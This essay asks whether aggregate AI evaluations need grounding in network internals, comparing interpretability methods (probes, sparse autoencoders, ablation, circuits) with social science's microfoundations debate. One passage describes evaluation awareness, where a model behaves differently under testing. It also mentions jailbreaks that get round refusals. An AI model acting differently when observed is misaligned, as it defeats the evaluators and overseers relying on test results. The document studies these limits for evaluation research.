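# Do overall evaluations of AI systems need grounding in the mechanisms of their components?

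## What overall evaluations claim, and what it means to ground them in components

An aggregate evaluation of an AI system is a claim about the system's overall behaviour, based on many tests of its outputs. Developers and regulators use such claims to decide whether a system is good or safe enough to release. A typical claim is "this model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests". The evaluator sends the model a large set of requests and calculates the fraction of replies that contain dangerous help, without examining the network that produced them. Some researchers consider this a serious gap and ask for mechanistic grounding, which is a tested account of how the parts inside the network produce the measured behaviour. Whether they are right depends first on what the claim means, and the claim about 1 in 1,000 requests can be read in at least four ways.

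### Four readings of one sentence

Read as a *descriptive claim*, the sentence is about how the model did on a stated set or distribution of tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden 2024) gives a precise notation for this. A task consists of many instances (here, individual requests), and a distribution fixes how often each kind of instance comes up. A system may respond differently to the same instance on different occasions, so its performance on an instance is the expected value of its response. The failure rate is the average of that performance over the distribution. A large enough random sample is sufficient to estimate this rate accurately, provided the graders agree on what counts as dangerous help, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what is inside the network. But the claim covers only the average. If every dangerous reply concerns one pathogen, people who ask about that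 pathogen might get dangerous help nearly every time while the overall rate stays below 1 in 1,000.

Most people who quote such a number are also making an *extrapolating claim*, that the behaviour seen in tests will continue in conditions that nobody tested. Burden argues that evaluation is for prediction, since anyone who calls a system fit for its purpose predicts acceptable performance on future instances. Such predictions are hard to support with tests because requests vary in topic, language, length, phrasing and much else, and the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of such dimensions. This problem is most serious where behaviour on one kind of request is a poor guide to behaviour on another. If similar requests mostly get similar treatment, far fewer samples are enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,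 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, raises a second worry, that two models can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that breaks when conditions change.

Burden's own remedy is for evaluators to measure capabilities instead of raw scores, still without examining the network's internals. For a system that solves mazes, the raw score is the percentage of test mazes solved, which depends on how hard those mazes are. A capability measure would give the largest maze the system reliably solves, which should hold steady when the mix of easy and hard mazes changes. This approach requires a good theory of what makes a task hard, which is much easier to develop for mazes than for dangerous requests.

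An *intervention claim* concerns how behaviour would change if someone retrained or edited the system, or deployed it differently. On this reading, the rate will stay below 1 in 1,000 even after a customer trains the model further on private data, or after the developer deletes a piece of knowledge from it. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model keeps changing after release, its evaluation describes an earlier version. An evaluator can make a change and rerun the tests, but this covers only the changes someone has thought to try.

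The last reading is the *absence claim*, that the system lacks a dangerous ability, aim or failure. A low failure rate comes nowhere near establishing this. A model that refuses 999 requests in 1,000 may hold all the knowledge it would take to answer them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what an evaluator must assume to get from test results to the conclusion that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities:

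- The evaluators have considered every relevant route by which the system could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good stand-ins, so that a system which fails them could not succeed at the real dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the system's full abilities, with no better prompt, tool or extra training left untried.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that without a justification for these assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions where the danger is human misuse, because testers can try to match the knowledge and resources of the people they worry about. They see no way at present to justify them for an AI system that acts on its own, since the system may find approaches that no human considered. Barez and colleagues say more bluntly that behavioural tests can only confirm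 that a capability is present. This is right about unqualified claims that a capability is absent, but testers can at least try to refute a bounded claim, for instance that no team of a given skill can extract the help within a month.

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model's internal activity represents that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If its behavior does change, a low failure rate may hold only under test conditions. Barez and colleagues warn that outputs alone often don't reveal this problem.

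### What a network consists of

Most of the systems at issue are language models built on a network design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises these lists in turn, and the network then gives a probability for every possible next token. The *weights* are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt. Anyone with a copy of the network can read both exactly and alter either.

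A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs one number. Neurons work on each token separately. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. At each position in the text, it computes a weight for each position it can read from and brings back a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Heads and blocks of neurons add their output to a running total called the *residual stream*, so the list of numbers for a token at any layer equals the starting list plus everything the parts have added so far. Because later parts read what earlier parts added, this sum doesn't fully show what each part contributed.

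A network can't be explained by listing what each neuron does, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads, and evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit. The favoured explanation is *superposition*. On this view, a network represents each concept as its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap slightly. A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap does little harm while few concepts are active at once. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work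 in which neurons acquired several meanings even though there were enough neurons for every concept to have its own.

Researchers have therefore moved to other units. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a network's internal activity that they take to represent one concept. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that they believe carry out one computation together. *Component* here means any part offered as a unit of explanation, whether a neuron, head, feature or circuit.

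Nearly all the evidence about components comes from a few tools. One is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one piece of information in a model's activations. They record activations on labeled prompts, such as dangerous and harmless requests, and fit a simple rule that separates the two groups, so a probe detects only what they chose to look for.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network, trained without labels, that represents each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features and then rebuilds the activation from those entries. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many entries at once. The rebuilt activations can lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a sparse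 autoencoder whose dictionary had 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Other tools change the network instead of reading it. In an *ablation*, researchers remove a component's contribution, often by setting its output to zero, and see how the behaviour changes. In *steering*, they add or subtract a direction in the activations to push behaviour towards or away from a concept. In *patching*, they copy activations from the network's run on one prompt into its run on another.

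### Readings, causes and mechanisms

*Internal evidence* is anything learned from a network's weights or activations, while *behavioural evidence* comes from inputs and outputs alone. Internal evidence includes findings of different strength, which people often confuse. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate the difference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Suppose a probe can predict from the activations at one layer whether a model will refuse a prompt. Researchers can then say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

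A *causal finding* requires researchers to change the network. If they overwrite the activations at that layer and the model refuses more or less often, they have shown that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. By Joshi and colleagues' standards, this result does not justify calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the same effect on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

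Even several causal findings about one component can leave its role unknown. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three mid-sized open models on simple tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. In one of them, a Qwen model, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, reducing its probability by a factor of about six and a half. On other kinds of task, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486. He could read information about the task from the heads he selected, and restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head was involved in choosing the operation.

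Quirke then patched the heads' activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If that activity carried the instruction "add", the model should have shifted towards the sum. It shifted by 1.209 in log-probability, but activity from a control prompt that asked for the same operation as the target produced a larger shift, 1.338. The heads had carried over the general context of the other prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. Quirke ran the full version of this test in only about 8 of his 15 combinations of model and task, and he does not claim that no component holds such an instruction. His case shows that a part can be necessary and readable while the obvious explanation of what it does is wrong.

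In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set three conditions that would have caught this problem. A pattern of activations counts as representing a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and researchers can make the model mistake one input for another by patching the pattern in. The evidence on the Qwen heads supports the first two conditions well but does not establish the third.

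A *mechanism* is an account of how the parts jointly produce the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps, and they require the steps of the account to match the steps inside the network, because two different procedures can produce the same output. The standard example comes from a very small transformer with two layers and no neuron blocks. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C holds the information that B came before. A second head, at the later B, attends to the position that holds this information and raises the probability of C. Ablating heads of this second kind damages the behaviour, as expected if the account is correct.

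Only an account of this sort is mechanistic grounding in the strict sense. For the claim about 1 in 1,000 requests, it would have to specify which components detect a dangerous request, how they cause a refusal, and on which requests the detection fails, and the failure rate would have to follow from that. In practice, circuits fall well short of this. According to Barez and colleagues, they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour they are supposed to account for, and a claim about one failure in a thousand depends on the variance left unexplained. Weaker internal evidence can still be useful. For example, a monitor can use a probe to flag dangerous requests accurately enough without anyone knowing why the probe works.

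### The model and the system around it

People also rarely use a language model by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which returns probabilities for the next token, from the *system*, which is the software that puts the model to use. The system may include a method for choosing tokens, standing instructions, tools such as web search, and other models. They write that "though models may think, only systems behave", and note that capability evaluations usually test systems.

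The failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might therefore depend little on the model. If a separate filter blocks most of the dangerous replies, even a perfect account of the model's components would not explain why the rate is so low, and the same model in another product without the filter would fail at a different rate. An account of each model explains even less when many AI agents work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such groups to flocks of birds and to markets, which may be hard to understand by analyzing each member. Grounding a claim about a system thus requires an account of both the model's components and how the model interacts with the rest of the system.

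### Three possible answers

One view is that mechanistic grounding is always required, so no aggregate evaluation deserves trust until someone can explain how the components produce the result. Another is that it is never required, and that better tests can do whatever an account of components could do. An intermediate view is that only some claims need grounding. Social scientists have long argued over a similar question, whether statements about economies or institutions need *microfoundations*, which are accounts of how individuals' actions link one large-scale social fact to another.

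The view that overall evaluations always need grounding in components is false if people can justifiably rely on even one kind of aggregate claim without an account of components. The descriptive claim looks like a strong candidate. The view that they never need such grounding is false if there is a claim for which behavioural evidence is not enough and an account of components supplies what is missing. Absence claims are the most likely example. Defenders of the middle view, that only some evaluations need grounding, have to specify which claims need it. They also have to deal with the possibility that, where tests of outputs are not enough, a probe or an ablation could fill the gap, so that the claim would need internal evidence but not a mechanism.

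## The dispute over microfoundations in the social sciences

Social scientists have argued for more than a century about how far explanations of society must refer to individual people. A historian may write that an economic depression led to a war, and a criminologist that rising unemployment led to more crime. Both claims link one large-scale fact to another without mentioning what any person believed, wanted or did. *Methodological individualists* hold that social scientists should explain such facts through individuals and their actions. *Methodological holists* think that explanations in terms of institutions, unemployment rates and other social facts are often adequate on their own. Around 1900, the German sociologist Max Weber defended the individualist view, while the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that sociologists should look for the cause of a social fact among earlier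 social facts.

### Replacing large-scale explanations, or adding to them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two disputes. In the older one, individualists want to replace all large-scale explanations with explanations about individuals. In the newer one, which became prominent around 1980, individualists accept large-scale explanations but insist that these always need microfoundations in the actions of individuals.

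Replacing social explanations with explanations about individuals is hard. In 1955 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out that nobody can say what a bank teller is without mentioning banks, or what a bank is without mentioning contracts and legal tender, so social terms can't be eliminated. But explaining something through its parts doesn't require defining it by them. Chemists explain how water behaves through its molecules, though the meaning of "water" doesn't include hydrogen. A better argument starts from the philosopher Harold Kincaid's observation that any number of different relations and beliefs among individuals could make up a revolution or a bureaucracy. A general law about revolutions therefore has no single counterpart in terms of individuals. But each revolution still consists of particular people doing things, and an individualist can ask for an account of them case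 by case. So even if large-scale explanations can't be replaced, they might still need microfoundations.

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a society consists of people and can't change unless something about the people or their belongings changes. Some individualists conclude from this that explanations of society must be in terms of people. The philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel, in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, calls this the ontological fallacy, because it draws a conclusion about the best explanation from a premise about what things consist of. A table consists of atoms, but "it wobbles because one leg is short" is still a good explanation. Individualists need another reason to require explanations in terms of people, and they have offered at least two.

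### Weber's reason and Elster's

Weber's reason came from his view of how we understand an action. In one of his examples, an observer sees a man chopping wood. The man may be earning a wage, gathering fuel or working off anger, and to find out which, the observer has to learn what he wants and believes. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, social scientists explain social phenomena by individual actions, and those actions by the mental states that motivate them. Weber called the individual the "atom" of sociology but doubted the comparison. Van Bouwel also doubts it, because an atom attaches no meaning to what it does. Weber's reason therefore applies only to parts that have something like beliefs and desires, which leaves open whether it could apply to the components of a network.

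In the 1980s the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster was trying to rescue what he could of Marx, who had often explained social arrangements by their benefits, for example by saying that the state persists because it serves the ruling class. Elster asked how the benefit keeps the state in existence. Somebody has to notice it, act on it, or be rewarded for producing it; otherwise the benefit may be a coincidence. To explain, he wrote, is to show "the nuts and bolts, the cogs and wheels". This demand for mechanisms would make sense for a clock as well as for a society, so it doesn't depend on Weber's point about understanding.

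The American sociologist James Coleman turned the demand into a diagram, which sociologists call Coleman's boat because of its shape. He illustrated it in 1986 with Weber's own thesis that Protestant religious doctrine helped to bring about capitalism. At the top, an arrow runs directly from the doctrine to the economic system. Coleman thought this arrow insufficient and replaced it with three steps through individuals:

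1. The doctrine shapes what individual believers value, for instance steady work and thrift.
2. People with those values behave differently in economic life. They work longer, spend less on luxuries and put their savings back into the business.
3. The behaviour of many such people combines into a capitalist economic system.

Coleman thought the third step was the most elusive. In the example, a thousand thrifty merchants can't make a capitalist economy without people to hire, customers who will buy, and courts that enforce contracts. Whether thrift leads to growth or hoarding depends on how all of these fit together, so someone could know everything about each merchant's values and still not know what the merchants would jointly produce. Social facts also play a large part in the diagram, since the doctrine comes first and institutions constrain what people do.

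Van Bouwel finds several answers to how much a researcher must supply to satisfy the demand for microfoundations. The sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg hold that all large-scale change happens through individuals, so an explanation that leaves them out is never satisfactory. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, wrote in 1994 that a large-scale explanation whose individual mechanisms are entirely unknown is no explanation at all. By 2012 he asked only that some plausible account of individuals exist before anyone offers the large-scale explanation, which need not include that account. This later demand is much easier to accept, because it would rule out a theory in which people consistently act against their own interests for no reason anyone can think of, but would still allow most good sociology.

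### Replies to the demand for mechanisms

One holist reply to the stronger versions grants that explanations need mechanisms but denies that the mechanisms must involve individuals. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates and unemployment goes up. An economist might explain this by saying that commercial banks lent less, and that firms which depended on loans stopped hiring. This explanation describes a mechanism whose parts are banks and firms, which is enough to show that requiring a mechanism is different from requiring individuals. An individualist will ask why the banks lent less, and the answer may well involve loan officers and their instructions. But by the same reasoning, one can ask why the loan officers acted as they did.

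According to the regress argument, if every causal link needs a mechanism beneath it, nobody has ever finished an explanation of anything. Events in the brain lie between a person's belief and action, chemical reactions lie between those events, and so on down to physics. John Watkins, a British philosopher who defended individualism in the 1950s, answered that human dispositions are a natural stopping place because everyone knows them from daily life. People do find explanations in terms of motives satisfying, but familiarity depends on the audience, and an economist may be just as familiar with interest rates. Petri Ylikoski, a Finnish philosopher, argued in 2012 that there is no fixed individual level at which all social explanations end, and that which level counts as lower depends on what one is trying to explain.

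The regress argument refutes the claim that every explanation needs a mechanism. It does not answer someone who asks for a mechanism in a particular case because the large-scale connection looks like a coincidence. Elster made this kind of complaint about the state and the ruling class, and pointing out that physics underlies everything would not answer it.

Kincaid appeals to practice instead. People accept that a ball broke a window without any account of how glass fractures, and scientists routinely accept similar explanations. If so, the mechanism theory of explanation sets a standard that successful explanations don't meet. But the example suits holists because its causal claim is easy to check. Everyone has seen balls break things, and anyone who doubts the claim can test it. The rise of capitalism happened only once, so nobody can repeat it to test whether it would have happened without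 Protestantism. Kincaid's argument shows that a causal claim can do without a mechanism when other evidence supports it well. When that evidence is thin, a mechanism may be the best support available, even if the finished explanation leaves it out.

The remaining reply is that some questions call for a purely large-scale answer. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Bouwel, drawing on the sociologist Theda Skocpol, asks why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 and not in 1750. By 1789 the French state was economically weak because it had spent heavily on the American War of Independence and faced growing competition from England. In 1750 it had neither problem. Van Bouwel considers this answer complete and thinks that details about what various Frenchmen believed and wanted would not improve it.

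He is right that the question matters here. If he had asked why a crowd attacked the Bastille on 14 July and not a week later, the answer would have to mention what people in Paris had heard and feared. But France had changed in many ways by 1789, and a historian still has to show that the state's weakness was the change that mattered. Part of the evidence is that the crown ran out of money and had to summon the Estates-General, an assembly that hadn't met since 1614. This fact describes part of the mechanism, and it supports the answer whether or not it belongs in the answer.

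Julian Reiss, a philosopher of economics, makes a related point about money. Prices tend to rise when the money supply grows, and this can happen by many different routes through individuals' behaviour. An explanation that cites the general tendency covers all these cases, while an account of one route covers only the cases where that route was at work. But knowing the tendency alone isn't enough to predict when it will fail. After 2008, several central banks created very large sums of money, and consumer prices rose much less than some economists had predicted, partly because commercial banks kept much of the new money as reserves. Foreseeing this required some knowledge of the route by which new money raises prices.

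### When the large-scale fact carries the explanation

These replies are mostly arguments that large-scale explanations are good enough. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) that they can be better than detailed ones, challenging Elster's assumption that more detail always improves an explanation. They considered a rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. A detailed explanation would list the people who lost their jobs, became frustrated and turned to crime. The large-scale explanation leaves these people out, but it shows that with so many out of work, crime would have risen anyway, since others would have taken their place if they had kept out of trouble. Jackson and Pettit call this comparative information, because it compares what happened with what would have happened in other circumstances. Without it, a city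 might try to prevent the next rise in crime by watching the people on the list.

Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, went further and argued that in such cases the large-scale property is the cause. They take a cause to be whatever systematically makes a difference to the effect, so C causes E only if E occurs when C occurs and does not occur when C does not. Their example is the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which they suggest failed at least partly because it had so many parties and no common interest.

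The large-scale property, having many parties with no common interest, meets both conditions. The summit fails when there are many such parties, and it would presumably have succeeded with a few parties who wanted the same thing. The exact collection of delegates who attended, with all their beliefs and aims, meets only the first condition. The summit fails given that collection, but it would still have failed if one country had sent a different delegation. On this definition, the large-scale property caused the failure and the exact collection of delegates did not, because the property's effect survives changes in the individuals who realise it.

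Whether the effect survives such changes is an empirical question, and Copenhagen is only an anecdote. *Der Spiegel* reported in 2010 that China and India had sabotaged the summit. If different choices by a handful of negotiators would have produced a treaty, then the failure was not robust in the required sense, and an explanation has to name them. List and Spiekermann accept this. They use their condition to separate cases that call for large-scale explanation from cases that call for explanation through individuals. This seems to be the most useful idea in the debate, because a researcher can try to find out which kind a given case is. The argument will not persuade someone who, like Elster, thinks of causation as a chain of local events.

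Individualists can also reply that both arguments compare a broad social description with an extremely detailed individual one, and depend largely on that detail. "People who lose their jobs and see no prospects are more likely to steal" is a claim about individuals, and it covers whoever happens to lose a job. Likewise, "most of the delegates wanted incompatible things" doesn't depend on which delegates came. Holists may answer that these claims still describe large-scale properties. The dispute is then largely about what to call individual and what to call social, which the two sides have never agreed on. Either way, a more detailed explanation can be a worse one, and the right amount of detail depends on which changes would have altered the outcome.

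### Lucas on what happens when policy changes

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas raised a problem that matters even to someone who only wants to predict the effects of a policy, not explain them. Governments were using large statistical models, fitted to past data, to make such predictions. Lucas granted that these models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate a new policy.

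A simple equation shows the problem. Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. When inflation is higher than people expected, firms mistake the general rise in prices for a better market for their own goods, and they hire. When people expect inflation correctly, unemployment is 5 whatever the inflation rate.

Suppose further that inflation has wobbled around 2 for decades and everyone expects 2. An economist who knows nothing of expectations and plots the past data will find that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The fit is excellent, and as long as policy stays the same, the equation forecasts unemployment correctly every year. It also seems to offer the government a bargain, since at 4 per cent inflation, unemployment should be 4 for good. The government accepts. If people expect each year whatever inflation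 was the year before, this is what happens:

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The old equation stopped being accurate once the government acted on it. Unemployment falls for one year and then returns to 5 per cent, but inflation has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent. To hold unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would have to keep inflation two points above expectations, which means 6 per cent in year 3, 8 in year 4, and so on. If it cuts inflation back to 2 per cent while people expect 4, unemployment rises to 6 per cent.

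In his own version, Lucas derives such an equation from sellers' decisions. Each seller sees the price in one market and can't tell how much of a rise is general inflation and how much is specific to that market. Only the specific part makes it worth producing more, so the seller responds to part of the surprise. Output rises above its trend by θβ times the gap between actual and expected prices (all in logarithms). β measures how strongly sellers respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their market, and θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If both variances equal 4, θ is a half. If the government makes the general price level more erratic and σ² rises to 12, θ drops to a quarter, because sellers have learned that most surprises are inflation. So the coefficient, 0.5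 in the simple example, would change with the policy.

The error can be large. Lucas examined the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's estimates of how an investment tax credit affects firms' spending on equipment. Their method assumed that firms would regard the credit as permanent, but governments often want such a credit to be temporary so that firms invest sooner to get it. Assuming a 14 per cent cost of capital and 15 per cent annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit that comes often but never lasts would have about 7 times the effect of one that firms expect to last. For a credit that is unavailable for an average of 5 years and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He warned that the exact ratios depended on how quickly firms adjust, and meant them only to show the order of magnitude.

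Lucas argued that the models forecast so well because forecasters didn't really trust their own equations. They kept re-estimating them, and when an equation had been predicting too high for several quarters, they lowered its predictions by the average error. These corrections work well for forecasting the next quarter but don't help predict the effects of an untried policy. Lucas concluded that his argument was fundamental for comparing policies but only occasionally significant for short-term forecasting.

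The Lucas critique shows that a regularity can hold throughout the past data and then fail when someone intervenes. Judging how often this happens, and how badly, takes evidence from each case. Keynesian economists, for instance, questioned whether shifts in expectations explained the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s.

The critique also doesn't prove that a model built from individuals will be stable. Lucas expected β to stay roughly constant because it reflects technology and tastes, but these also change, and people may change how they form expectations. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports a result by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed is itself open to the Lucas critique. This is because people who know that governments change their rules from time to time will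 allow for a change while the old rule is still in force, so a model that treats each rule as permanent gets their behaviour wrong.

The correct equation in the example also has no terms for individuals. Its variables are unemployment, inflation and expected inflation, which all describe the whole economy. It is correct because it includes expected inflation, which the old equation left out. Economists may have found that variable by thinking about individual sellers, as often happens in practice, but an economist with data from several policies might have found it without doing so. Lucas himself asked for an estimate of how a model's coefficients vary with the policy in force, and hoped to get one from past data where governments had announced their rules and people had understood them.

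### Adding individuals up

Economists who took Lucas seriously began to build their models of the whole economy from the choices of individuals. To get from those choices to totals, the third step in Coleman's diagram, they had to deal with a problem that mathematical economists had already described.

Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied what one can infer about a whole market if every consumer in it chooses rationally. They looked at *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount on offer. Individual rationality guarantees that total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double, because everyone's own goods are then also worth twice as much. Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what their own goods are worth.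 They showed that rationality guarantees practically nothing else. For any pattern of excess demand with these properties, at prices not too close to zero, there is a possible economy of perfectly rational consumers that produces it.

The consistency of each person's choices therefore largely fails to carry over to total demand. A market of rational people can have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and it need not move towards any of them. The theorem lets the theorist pick whatever tastes and possessions will produce the pattern, and demand in real populations may be much more regular. But to know whether it is, an economist needs facts about how tastes and incomes are distributed across the population, which can't be learned by studying the typical consumer.

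Many economists avoided the problem by treating the whole economy as one large household, the *representative agent*. Alan Kirman criticized this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that an imaginary household may react differently to a change in policy than the real households do, even if it matches their total choices beforehand. Suppose one household spends 90 cents of every extra dollar and another spends 50. As long as their incomes rise by equal amounts, a single household that spends 70 cents fits the data perfectly. If the government then taxes the thrifty household 100 dollars and gives the money to the other, the real households spend 40 dollars more in total, but the representative household's spending stays the same because total income hasn't changed. Kirman added that the representative household can prefer an outcome that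 every real household would reject.

This matters for Lucas's programme because its whole reason for modelling individuals was to capture their reactions to policy. Lucas's derivation avoids the difficulty by giving every seller the same β, which makes the sellers easy to aggregate. A model with one representative household has microfoundations in name, but it can fail under a new policy just as the old statistical equations did. Van Bouwel also cites the economist Simon Wren-Lewis, who found that once microfoundations were required, economists cared more about a model's internal consistency and tolerated a poorer match with the data. They left out features of real economies that were plain in the data because no one had yet derived them from individual choice.

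### Explanation, prediction and policy

Most of this dispute concerns explanation. Weber's appeal to beliefs and desires, Elster and Coleman's demand for mechanisms, the holists' replies, and Jackson and Pettit's comparative information are all about what makes a good account of a social fact. List and Spiekermann also argue about explanation, but forecasters can use their condition, since a relation that doesn't depend on who the individuals are should continue to hold when the individuals change. Lucas's critique concerns policy, and he thought it mostly didn't apply to short-term forecasting. Kirman's objection also concerns policy, while the results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu limit what anyone can predict about a whole market from the rationality of its members. Someone evaluating an AI system may want only to predict how it will behave, or what will happen if someone changes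 it. To object to such an evaluation, a critic has to give some reason to think that the measured pattern would not hold under new conditions or after the change, and it isn't enough that the evaluation explains nothing.

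## Are network components like individuals in a society?

In social science, the demand for microfoundations is for accounts of individual people. Applying it to AI means replacing people with neurons, attention heads, features or circuits. Networks and societies both consist of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to foresee. But the arguments for microfoundations relied on particular facts about people, such as that they have reasons for what they do and that their tastes stay the same when policy changes. An argument carries over to networks only if the facts it relies on are also true of the components.

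| | Person | Neuron or attention head | Feature | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers pick it out without a theory of the whole? | Yes | Yes, from the network's design | No, it depends on the tool and its settings | No, it depends on the task and on a cut-off |
| Does it have beliefs and aims of its own? | Yes | No sign of any | No, though it may represent something | No sign of any |
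| Does it keep its role across contexts? | Partly; people have several roles | Often not | More often than a neuron | Known only for the task studied |
| Does it stay fixed when someone changes the whole? | Tastes mostly, expectations less | Under new prompts yes, under retraining no | Not reliably under retraining | Its steps may last longer than its parts |
| Can researchers observe and alter it singly? | Only in part | Yes, exactly | Yes, as far as the tool is accurate | Yes, as far as they have found all its parts |

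### Picking out the unit

Anyone can count the people in a town without a theory of how the town works. Neurons and attention heads are almost as easy to count, because a network's designers decide how many there are and where each one goes. But one neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, so researchers turned to features. If features were like people, researchers should find the same ones with every good tool.

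In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Most of their work used eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some features helped the smaller autoencoder rebuild the network's activations more accurately, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary of 768 had nothing like it.

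However, a larger dictionary can combine simpler features instead of adding missing ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Since training penalises the use of many features at once, it favours the nine, although they add no information. Leask and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a further sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a large dictionary. It rebuilt each feature from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, was split into science, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E, and a few others. The rebuilt features captured only 55% of the variance in the originals, and the study covered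 two fairly small models. Still, it shows that how many features a network has, and which ones, depends partly on the dictionary size that researchers choose.

Circuits depend on such choices too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance on a task. This threshold is reasonable, but a stricter one would usually give a larger circuit.

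Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against neighbouring levels. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to a concept should check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it, and one who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them would be enough. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders differed in their individual features but matched in the subspaces these features occupied. A subspace is the set of all activations that a group of directions can produce together. There may therefore be stable units that are larger than single features.

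Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs or whole animals, depending on what they want to explain. If networks are similar, it isn't a problem that two tools yield different features, provided each set is useful for something. This view is far from methodological individualism, whose proponents decide on the right unit before the research begins.

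### Beliefs and aims

Weber wanted social scientists to explain society through individuals because people act on what they believe and want. Nothing in the workings of a neuron or an attention head suggests that it believes or wants anything. Researchers name features after concepts, but a feature can represent a concept without having beliefs about it. Williams and colleagues separate the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the pattern of activity inside the network, from its *content*, which is what the pattern represents. A feature for Einstein carries information about Einstein roughly as a road sign carries information about a town. If anything in an AI system has beliefs, the model or the whole system is a better candidate than its parts.

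The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the best-known picture of a mind as a society. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a child building a tower of blocks as the work of a hierarchy of simple agents, including one that finds a block, one that picks it up and one that puts it on the tower. Minsky insisted that each agent is mindless, because a theory that gave the agents minds would explain intelligence by assuming it. So his theory supports the search for mechanisms, but his agents lack the beliefs and aims that mattered to Weber. The theory is also a proposal about how a mind could work, and a trained network may not divide into such agents.

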